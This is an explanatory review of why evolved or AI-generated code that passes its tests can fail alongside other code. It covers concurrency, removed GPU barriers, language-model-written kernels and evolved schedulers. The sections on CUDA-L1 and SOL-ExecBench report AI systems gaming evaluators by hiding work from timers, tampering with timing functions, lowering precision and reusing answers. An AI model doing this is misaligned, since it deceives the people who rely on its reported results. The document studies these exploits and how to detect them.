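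Jones adds two conditions to a routine's specification. The rely-condition describes the changes that other threads may make to shared data while the routine runs. It is a written form of an environment assumption, which is anything a piece of code takes for granted about the software and hardware around it. The guarantee-condition limits the changes that the routine itself may make. Both compare an earlier state of the data with a later one, which Jones marks with a prime. Two routines can run side by side only if the guarantee of each implies the rely-condition of the other:

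guarantee₁ ⇒ rely₂ and guarantee₂ ⇒ rely₁.

Without a lock, the visitor routine relies on count′ = count, which means that no other thread changes count while it runs. The routine itself can guarantee only that it leaves count alone or raises it by one, so count′ = count or count′ = count + 1. This does not imply count′ = count, so two copies of the routine cannot safely run together. With a lock, each copy relies on other threads not changing count while it holds the lock, and guarantees to change count only while holding the lock itself. This guarantee implies what the other copy relies on, so the two can safely run together.

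A rely-condition can be much looser than "nothing changes". In one of Jones's examples, several tasks search different parts of an array for the first item with some property, and they share a variable t for the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on the array staying the same and on t never rising. It guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to a position where the item has the property. If every task meets these conditions, the search works however the tasks interleave. But lowering t takes a read, a comparison and a write, so an update can still be lost if another task changes t between those steps. In one version of the program, Jones therefore gives t to a separate task that handles one request at a time.

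If a specification has neither a rely condition nor a guarantee condition, Jones's default is that the routine relies on no other code changing the shared data and guarantees nothing about its own changes. Two such routines that can both write to the same data fail the rule, because each may change data that the other relies on staying the same.

An evaluator that runs each variant in isolation implicitly applies the same default. Nothing else touches the data during the test, so the rely-condition "nothing changes" is true in every run. The evaluator also does not measure how the variant would affect code running alongside it, so the variant guarantees nothing. A variant that needs complete isolation therefore gets the same correctness score as one that could tolerate interference.

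This default does no harm for many programs. Jones points out that the operating system should keep an isolated program isolated, and modern operating systems normally prevent one program from writing to another's private memory. However, threads within the same program have no such protection, and separate programs still share files and hardware.

To include these conditions in a fitness function, someone would have to write them for both the evolved routine and its neighbours. The evaluator could then run each variant beside a test program that changes the shared data in ways the rely-condition allows, and check every change the variant makes against its guarantee. This would be a better test, but it would still sample only some interleavings, whereas a proof covers all of them. Jones's 1983 rules also did not yet deal with deadlock, so the bank's two routines could satisfy them and still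 hang.

### When every part meets its specification

Code can also fail alongside other code when no thread loses data and no single part contains a mistake. Telephone engineers call this the feature interaction problem. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) describes a customer with two extra features. Call waiting alerts the customer to a second call during a conversation, and call forwarding when busy sends such a call to another number. When a second call arrives during a conversation, the system can apply only one of these features, so the customer goes without the other. Calder and colleagues note that developers usually build and test features in isolation, where this situation never arises.

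The number of cases grows quickly with the number of features. A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and, since a customer may have each feature on or off, 2ⁿ combinations. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) discusses five features that a customer should be able to combine freely: voice mail, call blocking, quiet time, selective forwarding, and ringing several phones at once. These five features have 10 pairs and 32 combinations, while thirty would have 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations.

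Some of the failures on Zave's list would be hard to foresee from either feature alone. In one, call blocking stops an unwelcome call from ringing, voice mail then treats the call as unanswered, and the unwelcome caller leaves a message. Another involves a feature that waits until two phones are idle, calls its own subscriber, and then calls the other person. If either call fails, it tries again soon after. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other. When both phones become free, the two copies start at almost the same moment, block each other, wait the same length of time and try again, and this can go on indefinitely. The feature works correctly when only one copy runs, but two copies can break a liveness requirement even though no lock is involved.

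Testing every pair would catch many such failures, if the evaluator could recognise them. Zave stresses that some interactions are useful and that people may disagree about others. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob is. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the same call should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary. The settings are the same in both cases, but the right behaviour depends on a fact about the office that neither forwarding rule contains, so someone has to decide what the combination should do before anyone can write a correct test for it.

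One such decision can cover many combinations. Zave gives the example of a system in which every feature for handling a busy line has a priority, and only the highest-ranking active feature runs. Developers can then add a new feature without changing the old ones. But the priority rule belongs to the whole system, and a fitness function for one feature would not normally include it.

The same thing happens when programmers work on shared code. Each edits a separate copy, and a version-control program merges the copies, reporting a conflict if both people edited the same lines. Suppose one programmer removes the lock from inside the visitor routine because it's faster for the calling code to take the lock once for a whole batch of visitors. They update every existing caller, and all the tests pass. Meanwhile, a colleague adds a new page that calls the routine and relies on the lock inside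 it, and those tests pass too. The edits are in different files, so they merge without any warning, and the new page now changes count without a lock.

Programmers call this a semantic merge conflict, because the text merges cleanly but the code's behaviour clashes. Evolved code can have the same problem, since both the evolved routine and the program around it can change. The search optimises a routine against one version of the surrounding program. If every caller in that version already holds the lock, a variant that drops its own lock is faster and still correct, and even an expert reviewer could approve it. The fault appears months later, when someone adds a caller that does not hold the lock. The evolved routine has not changed, and it would still pass all its original tests.

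### Testing tools that choose the interleaving

Finding concurrency bugs does not necessarily require testing all of the trillions of possible interleavings. Of the 105 bugs that Lu and colleagues studied, 101 involved no more than two threads, even though the server programs could run hundreds. About 92 per cent of the 105 were certain to appear if at most four memory accesses or lock operations happened in a particular order, whatever the rest of the interleaving. Both worked examples fit this description, as do many faults caused by a single missing lock, which is encouraging for testing evolved code.

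Testing tools can exploit this by controlling the order. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes CHESS, a Microsoft tool that schedules a program's threads. It runs one thread at a time and makes each repetition of a test follow a different interleaving, starting with those that have few preemptions, which are forced switches away from a thread that could have continued. The lost update and the deadlock each need only one preemption, and of the 184,756 interleavings of two ten-step threads, only 182 have two or fewer.

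Musuvathi and colleagues tried CHESS on a software library whose nightly tests ran some scenarios up to millions of times. One of these tests had hung once after many months without a failure. CHESS found a deadlock in just over twenty seconds, on its 6,737th interleaving, and could then replay it at will. The deadlock occurred only when one thread stopped after registering for a group of tasks but before receiving them, while another thread was halfway through cancelling the same tasks.

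Burckhardt and colleagues use random choices instead of a systematic search. They define the depth d of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is sufficient to trigger it. The lost update has depth 2, since thread 1 must read before thread 2 writes, and thread 2 must read before thread 1 writes. The deadlock also has depth 2. Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing, gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is not waiting. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it lowers the priority of the thread that is running. If a program has at most n threads and they execute at most k steps in total, each run finds a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

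1 / (n · kᵈ⁻¹).

For the two visitor threads, with six steps in total and a bug of depth 2, the bound is 1 in 12. The true chance is 1 in 3, because the method triggers the fault if it lowers the starting thread's priority between that thread's read and write, and two of the six possible steps have this effect. The bound falls quickly for longer programs and deeper bugs. With two threads and 1,000 steps, it is 1 in 2,000 at depth 2, so about 6,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding the bug. At depth 3, the bound is 1 in 2 million.

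Burckhardt and colleagues also tested the method on real software. They ran an ordinary stress test a million times on each of three programs with known bugs of depth 2 and saw no failures. Their scheduler, by contrast, triggered the bug in 70 per cent of runs of a compression program, 16 per cent of runs of part of a data-processing system, and 0.2 per cent of runs of the work queue. All three rates were far above the guaranteed minimum. For a simpler bug in another program, the rate was 49.2 per cent, slightly below the guaranteed 50, because the scheduler as implemented makes small extra changes so that no thread waits forever.

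An evolutionary search could use such a scheduler in its evaluator. It would have to time the variants in separate runs, because a program's speed when it runs one thread at a time is a poor guide to its normal speed. It should also draw new random schedules in each round, or it may settle on variants that happen to pass a fixed set of them.

However, the guarantee applies to only one input at a time, and the user has to supply the inputs. It also covers only the chance that the faulty interleaving occurs, so a separate check must recognise the failure. If the test of the visitor routine checks only that the program finishes, the variant will still pass even if the scheduler triggers the lost update in every third run. Because both tools run one thread at a time, they also miss faults that occur only when one processor core's writes reach another core out of order.

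The figures from Lu and colleagues also come from bugs that people had found, understood and fixed. The same programs may contain untraced bugs that need five threads and a dozen steps in a particular order. Lu and colleagues argue that unreported bugs probably matter less. That is reasonable for mature programs with millions of users, but less reasonable for a newly evolved routine that nobody has used.

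*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 of these bugs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One or two threads were enough to trigger 98.5 per cent of them. But 27.5 per cent appeared only when a particular interrupt occurred. An interrupt is a signal, often from a hardware device, that makes the processor break off and run other code. The study also found that 45 per cent could not appear in the virtual machines (simulated computers) used by Syzbot, the leading service for continuously testing Linux, because they depended on hardware or settings that those machines lack. On average, the concurrency bugs stayed in the code for 1,258 days before being fixed, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs in general.

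Two bugs that Lu and colleagues describe, one in MySQL and one in Mozilla, also depended on conditions outside the faulty code. MySQL had a monitor that shut down the server if any thread waited too long for a lock, on the assumption that such a wait meant a deadlock. With 2,048 worker threads, ordinary waits exceeded the limit and the server kept crashing. The Mozilla bug appeared only when a different program changed the same file at the same time. Even a scheduler that controls every thread in Mozilla cannot trigger that bug unless the tester also runs another program that changes the file.

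## What did evolution do to synchronisation in parallel GPU programs?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of threads at once. These threads often have to wait for one another at points in the program called barriers. Waiting takes time, so removing barriers can improve a program's score in a search that rewards speed. Two studies of an evolutionary tool called GEVO describe which barriers it removed from working programs and why the output usually stayed correct on the researchers' machines.

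### Kernels, warps and thread blocks

In GPU programming, a kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A program on the computer's main processor launches the kernel, and every GPU thread runs it on its own share of the data. The threads are grouped into thread blocks, and all the threads in a block run on the same part of the chip and can exchange data through a small, fast shared memory. The hardware divides each block into warps, which on NVIDIA's GPUs usually have 32 threads each.

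CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, has one barrier for a whole block and another for a single warp. Suppose each of the 32 threads in a warp writes a number into shared memory and then reads the number its neighbour wrote. A barrier between the two steps guarantees that every number is written before any thread reads it. On NVIDIA's older GPUs, the program would also work without a barrier, because the threads of a warp moved in lockstep, so all 32 wrote their numbers before any of them read.

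### How GEVO changes and scores a kernel

In *GEVO*, Liou, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from working kernels, as genetic improvement does. GEVO works on LLVM-IR, a form between source code and the instructions a chip executes. It makes 256 copies of the kernel and applies three random edits to each. An edit copies, deletes, moves, swaps or replaces an instruction, or replaces one of the values an instruction uses. Many edits leave an instruction without a value it needs, so GEVO supplies another value of the right type, or the constant 1.0 if there is none. It runs each edited kernel on the tests straight away and tries another edit if the kernel fails. Typically 5 to 30 per cent of edits pass. To combine two variants, GEVO pools their edits, shuffles them and divides them into two new lists.

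Fitness is the average run time over the tests, and GEVO rejects any variant whose output differs from the original's. The tests used the inputs supplied with each program and three random sets, each containing tens of thousands to millions of values. After the search, the researchers checked the best variant on new sets from the same generator, which guards against overfitting to particular numbers. But the search and the final check both ran on the same model of GPU, NVIDIA's Tesla P100, so a variant could depend on how that model behaves without affecting its score.

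The researchers ran GEVO for 48 hours on each of 13 programs from the public Rodinia benchmark suite. On average, the kernels became 49.48 per cent faster than versions the compiler had already fully optimised, although three did not improve. The largest gain, 412 per cent, came from a program that looks up records in a tree. One of its inputs already contained the positions that the kernel was supposed to find, so GEVO removed almost the whole kernel. The output was identical in every test, but it will stay correct only as long as callers supply the correct positions in that input.

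### Barriers that did nothing and barriers that did something

Deleting block-level barriers was one of GEVO's most common improvements. The benchmark nw, which aligns two sequences, contains this pattern:

```
each thread writes its part of ref
barrier
each thread writes its part of temp's first column
barrier
each thread writes its part of temp's first row
barrier
each thread reads ref and temp
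```

In this fragment, no thread reads anything until after the last barrier, so the two earlier barriers only make threads wait. GEVO deleted them, which is safe on any GPU because the remaining barrier separates every write from every read. Ordinary compilers leave such barriers in because they cannot determine which ones a program needs. When the researchers removed the needless synchronisation from nw by hand, the gain over the unoptimised program was nearly twice what the compiler alone had achieved.

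GEVO also deleted a barrier from lud, a benchmark that splits a matrix into two triangular ones, but for a different reason. The programmer had made each thread block exactly as large as a warp. On the P100 the threads of a warp move in lockstep, so the whole block stayed in step without a barrier, and the output was unchanged in every test. The variant works only because the chip runs each warp in lockstep, an assumption that appears in neither the code nor the fitness function.

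Another deletion in lud removed a store, an instruction that writes a value to memory. Each thread repeatedly updates a number, and the compiled program kept a working copy in the thread's private storage and also wrote every new value to shared memory. With the store deleted, another thread that read the number partway through would get a stale value. Liou and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the kernel's output did not change. They describe GEVO as giving up some of the program's exact meaning for speed.

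In a further experiment, GEVO accepted variants whose output differed from the original program's by up to 1 per cent. The benchmark hot simulates the temperature of a computer chip on a grid, and each thread updates one spot using the ambient temperature and the temperatures of neighbouring spots. GEVO removed more of the barriers that kept the neighbours' values current, and the speed gain rose from 27.3 to 38 per cent. The output varied slightly from run to run, which suggests a race condition, but it always stayed within the limit.

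Liou and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The program still synchronises the whole grid each time it relaunches the kernel, so old values may not survive for long. The test data may also have hidden the effect, because the surroundings were more than 200 degrees colder than the grid, while neighbouring spots usually differed by less than 10 degrees, so a slightly old value from a neighbour made little difference. If the data is the reason, the variant might exceed the limit on a chip with one very hot spot.

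### What changed with Volta

Volta, the GPU generation after the P100's, ended strict lockstep. As *Predictive Data Race Detection for GPUs* (2021) explains, each thread now has its own program counter, which records the instruction it has reached, so threads in the same warp can be at different instructions. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Volta*, programmers can no longer assume that a warp runs in lockstep, or that one thread's writes are visible to the others without synchronisation. NVIDIA's *Using CUDA Warp-Level Primitives* calls code that relies on such implicit synchronisation unsafe, and warns that its behaviour may change between GPUs, between versions of the programming tools, or even between runs.

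The lud variant is code of this kind. But Liou and colleagues ran all their 2020 experiments on the P100, and neither GEVO study reports running the variant on a Volta chip. NVIDIA's guidance implies that it could fail there, but nobody has tested this. The variant might even work nearly every time, because the compiler and the hardware still try to keep a warp's threads together for speed. A few hundred test runs could then easily miss the fault.

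A programmer could probably have got the same speed without the risk by replacing lud's block-level barrier with a warp-level one. NVIDIA notes that its compiler may leave out warp-level barriers on older GPUs, where lockstep makes them redundant. The replacement might therefore run as fast as having no barrier on the P100 and still protect the program on Volta. But because it would score no better on the P100 than a version with no barrier, GEVO would not have selected for it.

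*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug with almost the same structure. The example is a matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines, with one warp in each block. The threads repeatedly load part of a matrix into shared memory, use it, and load the next part over it. Without a barrier at the end of each round, one thread may overwrite numbers that another is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test on a given GPU because the warp may happen to finish reading before any thread writes, although NVIDIA's instruction set does not guarantee that order.

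LARK certifies a kernel only if a computer-checked proof shows that its threads do not conflict in this way. Zhang and colleagues applied it to ten kernels from popular open-source software for running language models. It verified nine and exposed a previously unknown data race in the tenth, so missing synchronisation is not unique to evolved code.

An evaluator could also check for missing synchronisation directly, rather than relying on wrong output to reveal it. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (2026) defines a data race as two threads accessing the same memory address without synchronisation, when at least one of them writes to it. *Predictive Data Race Detection for GPUs* applies this idea even to threads in the same warp, because of Volta. A detector with that rule should flag the lud variant even on a P100, where its output is correct. A search that rejected flagged variants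 could still delete the two needless barriers in nw.

### Alignment and a lung simulation

Liou, Awan and colleagues applied GEVO to two scientific programs in *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (2022). They used the P100 and another GPU of the same generation, as well as the V100, a Volta chip.

One of the programs, ADEPT, aligns genetic sequences. GEVO scored each variant on 30,000 pairs of sequences, and the researchers checked the final program on 4.6 million other pairs, allowing no errors. They ran GEVO on an early version of ADEPT and a later one that an expert had tuned by hand. GEVO made the early version about 30 times faster, mainly by deleting code in which all the threads repeatedly cleared the same memory and waited for each other. The expert had deleted the same code.

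On the P100, GEVO made the hand-tuned version 28.9 per cent faster. The best variant contained 1,394 edits. The researchers tested the edits one at a time and discarded any whose removal slowed the program by less than 1 per cent. This left 17 edits and a gain of 28 per cent, so the other 1,377 together added less than one percentage point. Discarding them barely affects speed, removes any side effects they had that the tests missed, and leaves far less for a person to review.

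Reviewers cannot always judge the remaining edits separately, though, because 12 of the 17 depended on one another. The four edits in the most important group made the threads exchange data through shared memory instead of their private registers. Three of these edits broke the program when applied alone, and the search took 221 generations to find all four.

Most of the improvements found on the P100 also worked on the V100, but a small part of the code that GEVO had evolved from the hand-tuned version could not run there directly. The researchers measured this result, whereas lud's failure on Volta is only a possibility. They do not attribute the measured result to synchronisation.

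On the V100, one edit removed a warp-level synchronisation and made ADEPT 4 per cent faster. Before threads in a warp exchange values between registers, the program has to establish which threads are taking part. ADEPT's developers had used two instructions for this. One reports which threads are running together at that moment, and the other also makes the threads wait for each other. The edit removed the second instruction. It gave no gain on the P100, which fits the idea that this instruction makes threads wait only on Volta.

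NVIDIA's programming guide recommends the waiting instruction in this situation, yet the edited program passed every test. A fault that struck one pair in 100,000 at random would almost certainly have appeared among 4.6 million pairs, so the tests are good evidence that the edit works on that chip, with that software and load. But the tests varied the sequences and did not deliberately vary how the threads were scheduled. Liou and colleagues say they cannot determine when the deletion is safe, because Volta's scheduler design is proprietary.

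The other program, SIMCoV, simulates the spread of the COVID-19 virus through a lung, which it represents as a grid of points. Even the original program's results depend on thread scheduling, because two immune cells may try to move to the same point and the GPU's scheduler determines which one gets there. The evaluator therefore could not require identical output and accepted results that were statistically close. This makes a new race condition harder to notice, because its effects could look like the existing variation.

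GEVO scored SIMCoV variants on a 100×100 grid. The program adds up signals from each point's neighbours, so it first checks whether the point is on the edge, where a neighbour is missing. These boundary checks made up 31 per cent of the kernel's instructions. GEVO disabled them, which made the program 20 per cent faster but let it read memory outside the grid. The variant passed on the small grid but crashed on a 2500×2500 grid.

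About 4 per cent of the small grid's points lie on its edge, compared with 0.16 per cent for the large grid, so the test on the small grid had run the faulty reads many times. The fault presumably did not show because the memory just outside the small grid happened to be readable. Whether it shows depends on what surrounds the data in memory, which the fitness function did not control.

Liou and colleagues repaired the program by surrounding the grid with extra points of value zero, so that the program could safely read past the original edge. The repaired version kept a gain of 14 per cent. The evolved edit had revealed a time-consuming part of the program, but a person had to make the shortcut safe. Even the larger check used a smaller grid than the 10,000×10,000 one in the original SIMCoV study, because a grid of that size did not fit in the GPU's memory.

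The researchers call GEVO's freedom to change a program's exact behaviour "both a strength and a limitation". The strength shows in the 2020 study, where GEVO made a kernel for learning to recognise handwritten digits 3.24 times faster, partly by letting its main loop stop sooner. Accuracy on the official test images rose slightly, from 98.37 to 98.5 per cent. A rule requiring identical results would have excluded this variant.

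The limitation is that tests alone decide which changes are acceptable. In 2020 the researchers said GEVO was not intended for software where correctness is critical, such as the inner loops of aircraft software. In 2022 they suggested that developers study each useful edit and then adopt it, write better tests, or borrow the idea. One edit made ADEPT 1 per cent faster by adding a write to memory that no later code reads. The researchers could not explain the speedup, and suggested that developers might remove such edits or design new tests for them.

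### Kernels written by language models

In *AVO* (2026), an AI agent makes the edits in an evolutionary search. It spent seven days evolving kernels for attention, the step in which a language model relates parts of a text to each other. The best kernels were up to 3.5 per cent faster than NVIDIA's library and up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4, a specialised alternative. Some of the gains involved changes to synchronisation and to the order of memory operations. The agent consults documentation as it works, so it can learn that an exchange within a warp needs a barrier. However, leaving the barrier out still improves a score based only on speed and tests.

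Benchmarks for GPU kernels written by language models have a problem similar to SIMCoV's with small tests. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), the published benchmarks test each kernel at one fixed input size. KernelBench, which is widely used, draws five random inputs at that size, so a kernel can pass and still fail at another size. The researchers built a set of 24 kernels and planted typical mistakes in nine of them. Testing with more varied inputs and a more precise reference caught all nine and passed the 15 correct kernels. Because the researchers chose the mistakes, the experiment does not show how often language models make them.

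*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) examines a kernel that a language model optimised over 13 rounds. The simple reference version had no barriers, while the optimised one had about 6,400 at block level and 102,000 at warp level. The optimised kernel also read shared memory beyond the end of its data. This does no harm on current GPUs and the tests pass, but nothing guarantees that it will be harmless on future ones.

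### Work that the timer missed

Code that runs concurrently can also make an evaluator measure running time incorrectly. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model in response to a score, to train a language model to write fast kernels. This is not evolution, but the training relied on the same kind of evaluator, which checks a kernel's output and measures its speed.

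A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but the evaluator's timer covered only the main queue. In 82 of 250 tasks (32.8 per cent), the generated program put work in other queues and so appeared faster than it was. The overall speed-up seemed to be 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. Li and colleagues changed the evaluator to wait for all concurrent work before stopping the clock. With this and other safeguards, they reported a median speed-up of 1.42 times. An evolutionary search using the original timer would have scored the same programs highly.

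Li and colleagues also ran each measurement on a GPU that no other program was using, because sharing the GPU made the times vary too much. This makes comparisons between kernels more reliable, but it doesn't measure how a kernel performs beside other programs or how much it slows them down.

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) recorded how often AI agents exploited an evaluator while optimising kernels. The agents worked in rounds and could build on valid solutions from earlier rounds, much as an evolutionary search builds on its best variants. Automatic checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent. The most common exploit, in 259 submissions, was using less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 interfered with the timing functions, 100 hid work in other queues, and 67 reused earlier answers. These figures include only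 the exploits that the checks caught.

Lin and colleagues closed the gap in the timer by banning kernels from using more than one queue. This also excludes kernels that use extra queues legitimately. They consider the restriction acceptable because the large computations they study usually gain little from extra queues.

### Testing a kernel inside its framework

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RealisticTritonBench* that a generated kernel should be tested inside the framework that will use it. A framework is the software that trains or runs an AI model, and it calls many kernels in turn. They gave language models 31 tasks taken from real changes to three open-source frameworks. On average, 43.23 per cent of the resulting kernels passed all their unit tests, which check a kernel in isolation. Inside the framework, only 18.71 per cent also kept the AI model's accuracy and ran almost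 as fast as the human developers' version, or faster. Stronger versions of the language models tested have since appeared.

In one case, the human-written kernel added up a list of products in a fixed order. The generated kernel split the sum among groups of threads, which added their shares to the total in whatever order they finished. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

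The generated kernel's output therefore varied from run to run on the same input. It also rounded some numbers differently from the original. The kernel passed every unit test, and the errors in a single call were tiny. But these errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of steps, and eventually lowered the model's score on a test of mathematical word problems.

Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can set the right error limit by looking at the kernel alone, because the limit depends on how often the model calls the kernel, how long the model's answers are, and how precise its other calculations are. GEVO's limit of 1 per cent has the same weakness, and Liou and colleagues said in 2020 that they had chosen it arbitrarily.

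Testing in the framework also fixes the gap in the timer, because a separate program sends a request to the AI model and measures the time until the answer arrives. That time includes all the work needed for the answer, whichever queue or thread does it, and the kernel cannot alter a clock that runs in another program. Reusing old answers is also unlikely to work, because the data changes over thousands of calls and wrong values soon reduce the model's accuracy.

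Testing every variant this way is slow. In one of the 2020 experiments, Liou and colleagues scored variants of a kernel by using each one to train an image-recognition network. They shortened the training to about a minute, but seven days of search produced only 20 generations. A search could run the framework test only on its best few variants, as with long tests for rare races.

A framework test still covers only the hardware it runs on. Huang and colleagues used a server with eight NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPUs. A kernel with a missing barrier could pass all their tests on that server but fail on another GPU model.

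## How do evolved schedulers and caching rules behave on workloads outside their tests?

A scheduler decides which task runs next or which machine runs it, and a caching rule decides which data to keep in fast memory when there is no room for all of it. These decisions rarely have a single correct answer, so an evaluator usually can't check them against a reference as it can a GPU kernel's output. People instead score these programs by how well they perform on a few sample workloads, or patterns of incoming work, but decisions that suit one workload may suit another badly. Schedulers and caching rules also share out resources that other programs need, so a poor one can slow down software that has no faults itself.

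### Comparing an evolved program with its original

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, looked for valid workloads on which evolved programs do worse than the human-written programs they came from. The five applications were ordering database transactions, balancing load between GPUs, placing language models on GPUs, planning cheap data transfers between cloud providers, and rearranging table rows so that successive prompts to a language model share more text. The researchers ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) on each application, with either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 writing the variants, and tested the highest-scoring program from each of the 30 combinations.

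Their tool, AIChilles, runs the original and the evolved program on the same workload. Suppose the original produces a result of quality q in time t with peak memory m, and the evolved program's figures are q′, t′ and m′. The tool records a weakness in any of four cases:

- the evolved program crashes or returns an invalid result, and the original does not;
- t′ > Fₜ · t, where the tester chooses the factor Fₜ;
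- m′ > Fₘ · m, where the tester chooses Fₘ;
- q′ < q.

The original program serves as the specification, as in genetic improvement, but here it also sets a standard for time and memory use. A tester can see that the evolved program's schedule is worse than the original's without knowing the best possible schedule.

The comparison is fair only if the workload is valid. A crash would not count, for example, if the workload included a language model too large for any of the GPUs, because no program could place it. The rules for a valid workload are often scattered through an application's code, and some are only implied. AIChilles first parses the evaluator and collects the parameters that describe a workload, such as constants and default values. A language model then reads the source files, gives each parameter a range, and infers rules that connect them, such as the maximum model size that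 fits on one GPU. AIChilles generates workloads from these rules and runs the original program on them. If the original fails, AIChilles uses the error message to help correct the rules, and at most one correction was needed. When Zhou and colleagues simply asked a language model for the parameters, the number it listed varied widely between attempts.

AIChilles uses a separate AI agent for each of the four types of weakness, because a single agent that has found one crash tends to keep producing similar ones. An agent alters a workload, and the tool runs the evolved program on it and counts how often each line of code runs. If the pattern of counts is new, the tool also runs the original program and measures the gap between the two; otherwise it moves on. For each pattern, an archive keeps the workload with the largest gap, and the agents build new workloads from those in the archive. This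 is itself an evolutionary search, in which the workloads are the variants and a workload scores higher the worse the evolved program does compared with the original.

### Forty-nine weaknesses

The search found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 of them the evolved program was much slower than the original, in 11 it used much more memory, in 7 it failed, and in 6 it produced a worse result. Zhou and colleagues counted workloads as one weakness if they caused the same type of problem and the same function in the evolved program was mainly responsible.

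Three conventional automated testing methods and a single AI agent, each given the same parameter ranges and six-hour limit, found some crashes but none of the cases of worse results, which often depend on a particular combination of settings. On three of the five applications, AIChilles found nothing new after the first 30 minutes.

The weaknesses were unevenly spread. All six model-placement programs had at least one weakness, while the load balancer that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5 had none. Engram's programs failed or ran slowly on some workloads, but the search found no excess memory use or worse results in them. Transaction scheduling had the most cases of slow running. Its evaluator rewards a schedule that finishes early, regardless of how long the program takes to find it.

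These figures don't measure how often the programs would fail in use, because AIChilles searches for the worst cases and deliberately varies settings that the original evaluators held constant, such as the number of GPUs. The number of programs counted as slow depends on the factor Fₜ. Users may want a program that takes longer to find a better answer, but a crash on a workload that the original program handles is harder to excuse.

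### A list of eight and a batch of twenty

One of the crashes occurred in a load balancer for mixture-of-experts models. These are language models divided into many parts, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Popular experts can overload their GPUs, so the balancer gives them extra copies, or replicas, to share the work. The original program and the one that AdaEvolve produced with Claude Opus 4.6 assign the replicas differently:

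```
original:
  for each new replica:
    find the expert with the most load per replica
    give it the new replica

evolved:
  for each batch of up to 20 new replicas:
    list the most loaded experts, up to 20
    for each replica in the batch:
      give it to the next expert on the list
```

The evolved version assumes that the list of experts is as long as the batch. With 8 experts and 288 replicas, a batch of 20 gets a list of only 8 experts, and the program crashes when it tries to read the ninth. Tests with at least 20 experts can't reveal this fault because the list is always long enough. The original handles this case, and the evolved program doesn't warn the operator that it can't, though an operator might never want 288 replicas of 8 experts.

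The batches can also give a worse result without causing a crash. Suppose three experts with loads of 90, 20 and 10 have one replica each, and three more replicas are available. The original program gives all three to the busiest expert, because that expert has the highest load per replica before each addition (90, then 45, then 30). Its four replicas end up with a load of 22.5 each. The evolved program makes its list once and gives each expert one more replica, which leaves the busiest expert's two replicas with a load of 45 each. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, the evolved program's balance fell further behind the original's as they added experts and layers.

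### From 45 lines to 456

The model-placement program decides which GPUs run which language models. Each model needs spare memory on its GPU for the requests it is handling, so the score is based on pressure, which is the request load of a GPU's models divided by the GPU's remaining memory. A placement scores better when the highest pressure on any of its GPUs is lower. The original 45-line program sorts the models and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest pressure at that moment.

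Engram's version, written with Claude Opus 4.6, scored higher and takes 456 lines. It tries several sorting orders with several placement rules. After each attempt, it makes up to 25 rounds of repairs, testing for every pair of GPUs whether swapping models between them would help. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs, but 64 form 2,016, so a repair method that is fast enough on a small test cluster can become slow on a large one. OpenEvolve's version has only 66 lines, but for every GPU it considers, it also checks all the others. Zhou and colleagues found that evolved placement code took longer to run than the original, and the times kept growing as they changed the workload.

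They also argue that both evolved versions can choose worse placements than the original. OpenEvolve's version sorts models by request load multiplied by size, so it may place small but busy models last. Engram's version accepts only swaps that help immediately, so it may miss a better placement that needs two swaps. The argument is stronger for OpenEvolve's version, since the automated search found no case of worse results in any Engram program.

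A transaction scheduler evolved by AdaEvolve explores many partial schedules and stores every one it has scored, whereas the original builds one schedule and considers a fixed number of candidates for each position. One of the evolved scheduler's loops stops after a set number of failed attempts, but each success resets the count to zero, so the loop can run for a long time if it keeps finding small improvements. The improvements soon run out on a small test workload, but on a large one the running time and the number of stored schedules keep growing.

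### Penalising the weaknesses during the search

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent these faults, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, they added a warning about all four types of weakness to the prompt. In the other, AIChilles ran 100 rounds of searching for weaknesses in each new variant. If it found any, they penalised the variant and gave the language model the workload that exposed them.

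| Application | Original | Evolved | Evolved with warnings | Evolved with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Row reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Data transfer (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

All five programs produced with the warnings still had at least one weakness. The transaction scheduler lost much of its gain and still used too much time and memory on some workloads. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs produced with penalties, but the gain over the original fell from 19 per cent to zero for model placement and from 49 to 3.9 per cent for transaction scheduling, while the load balancer's score rose.

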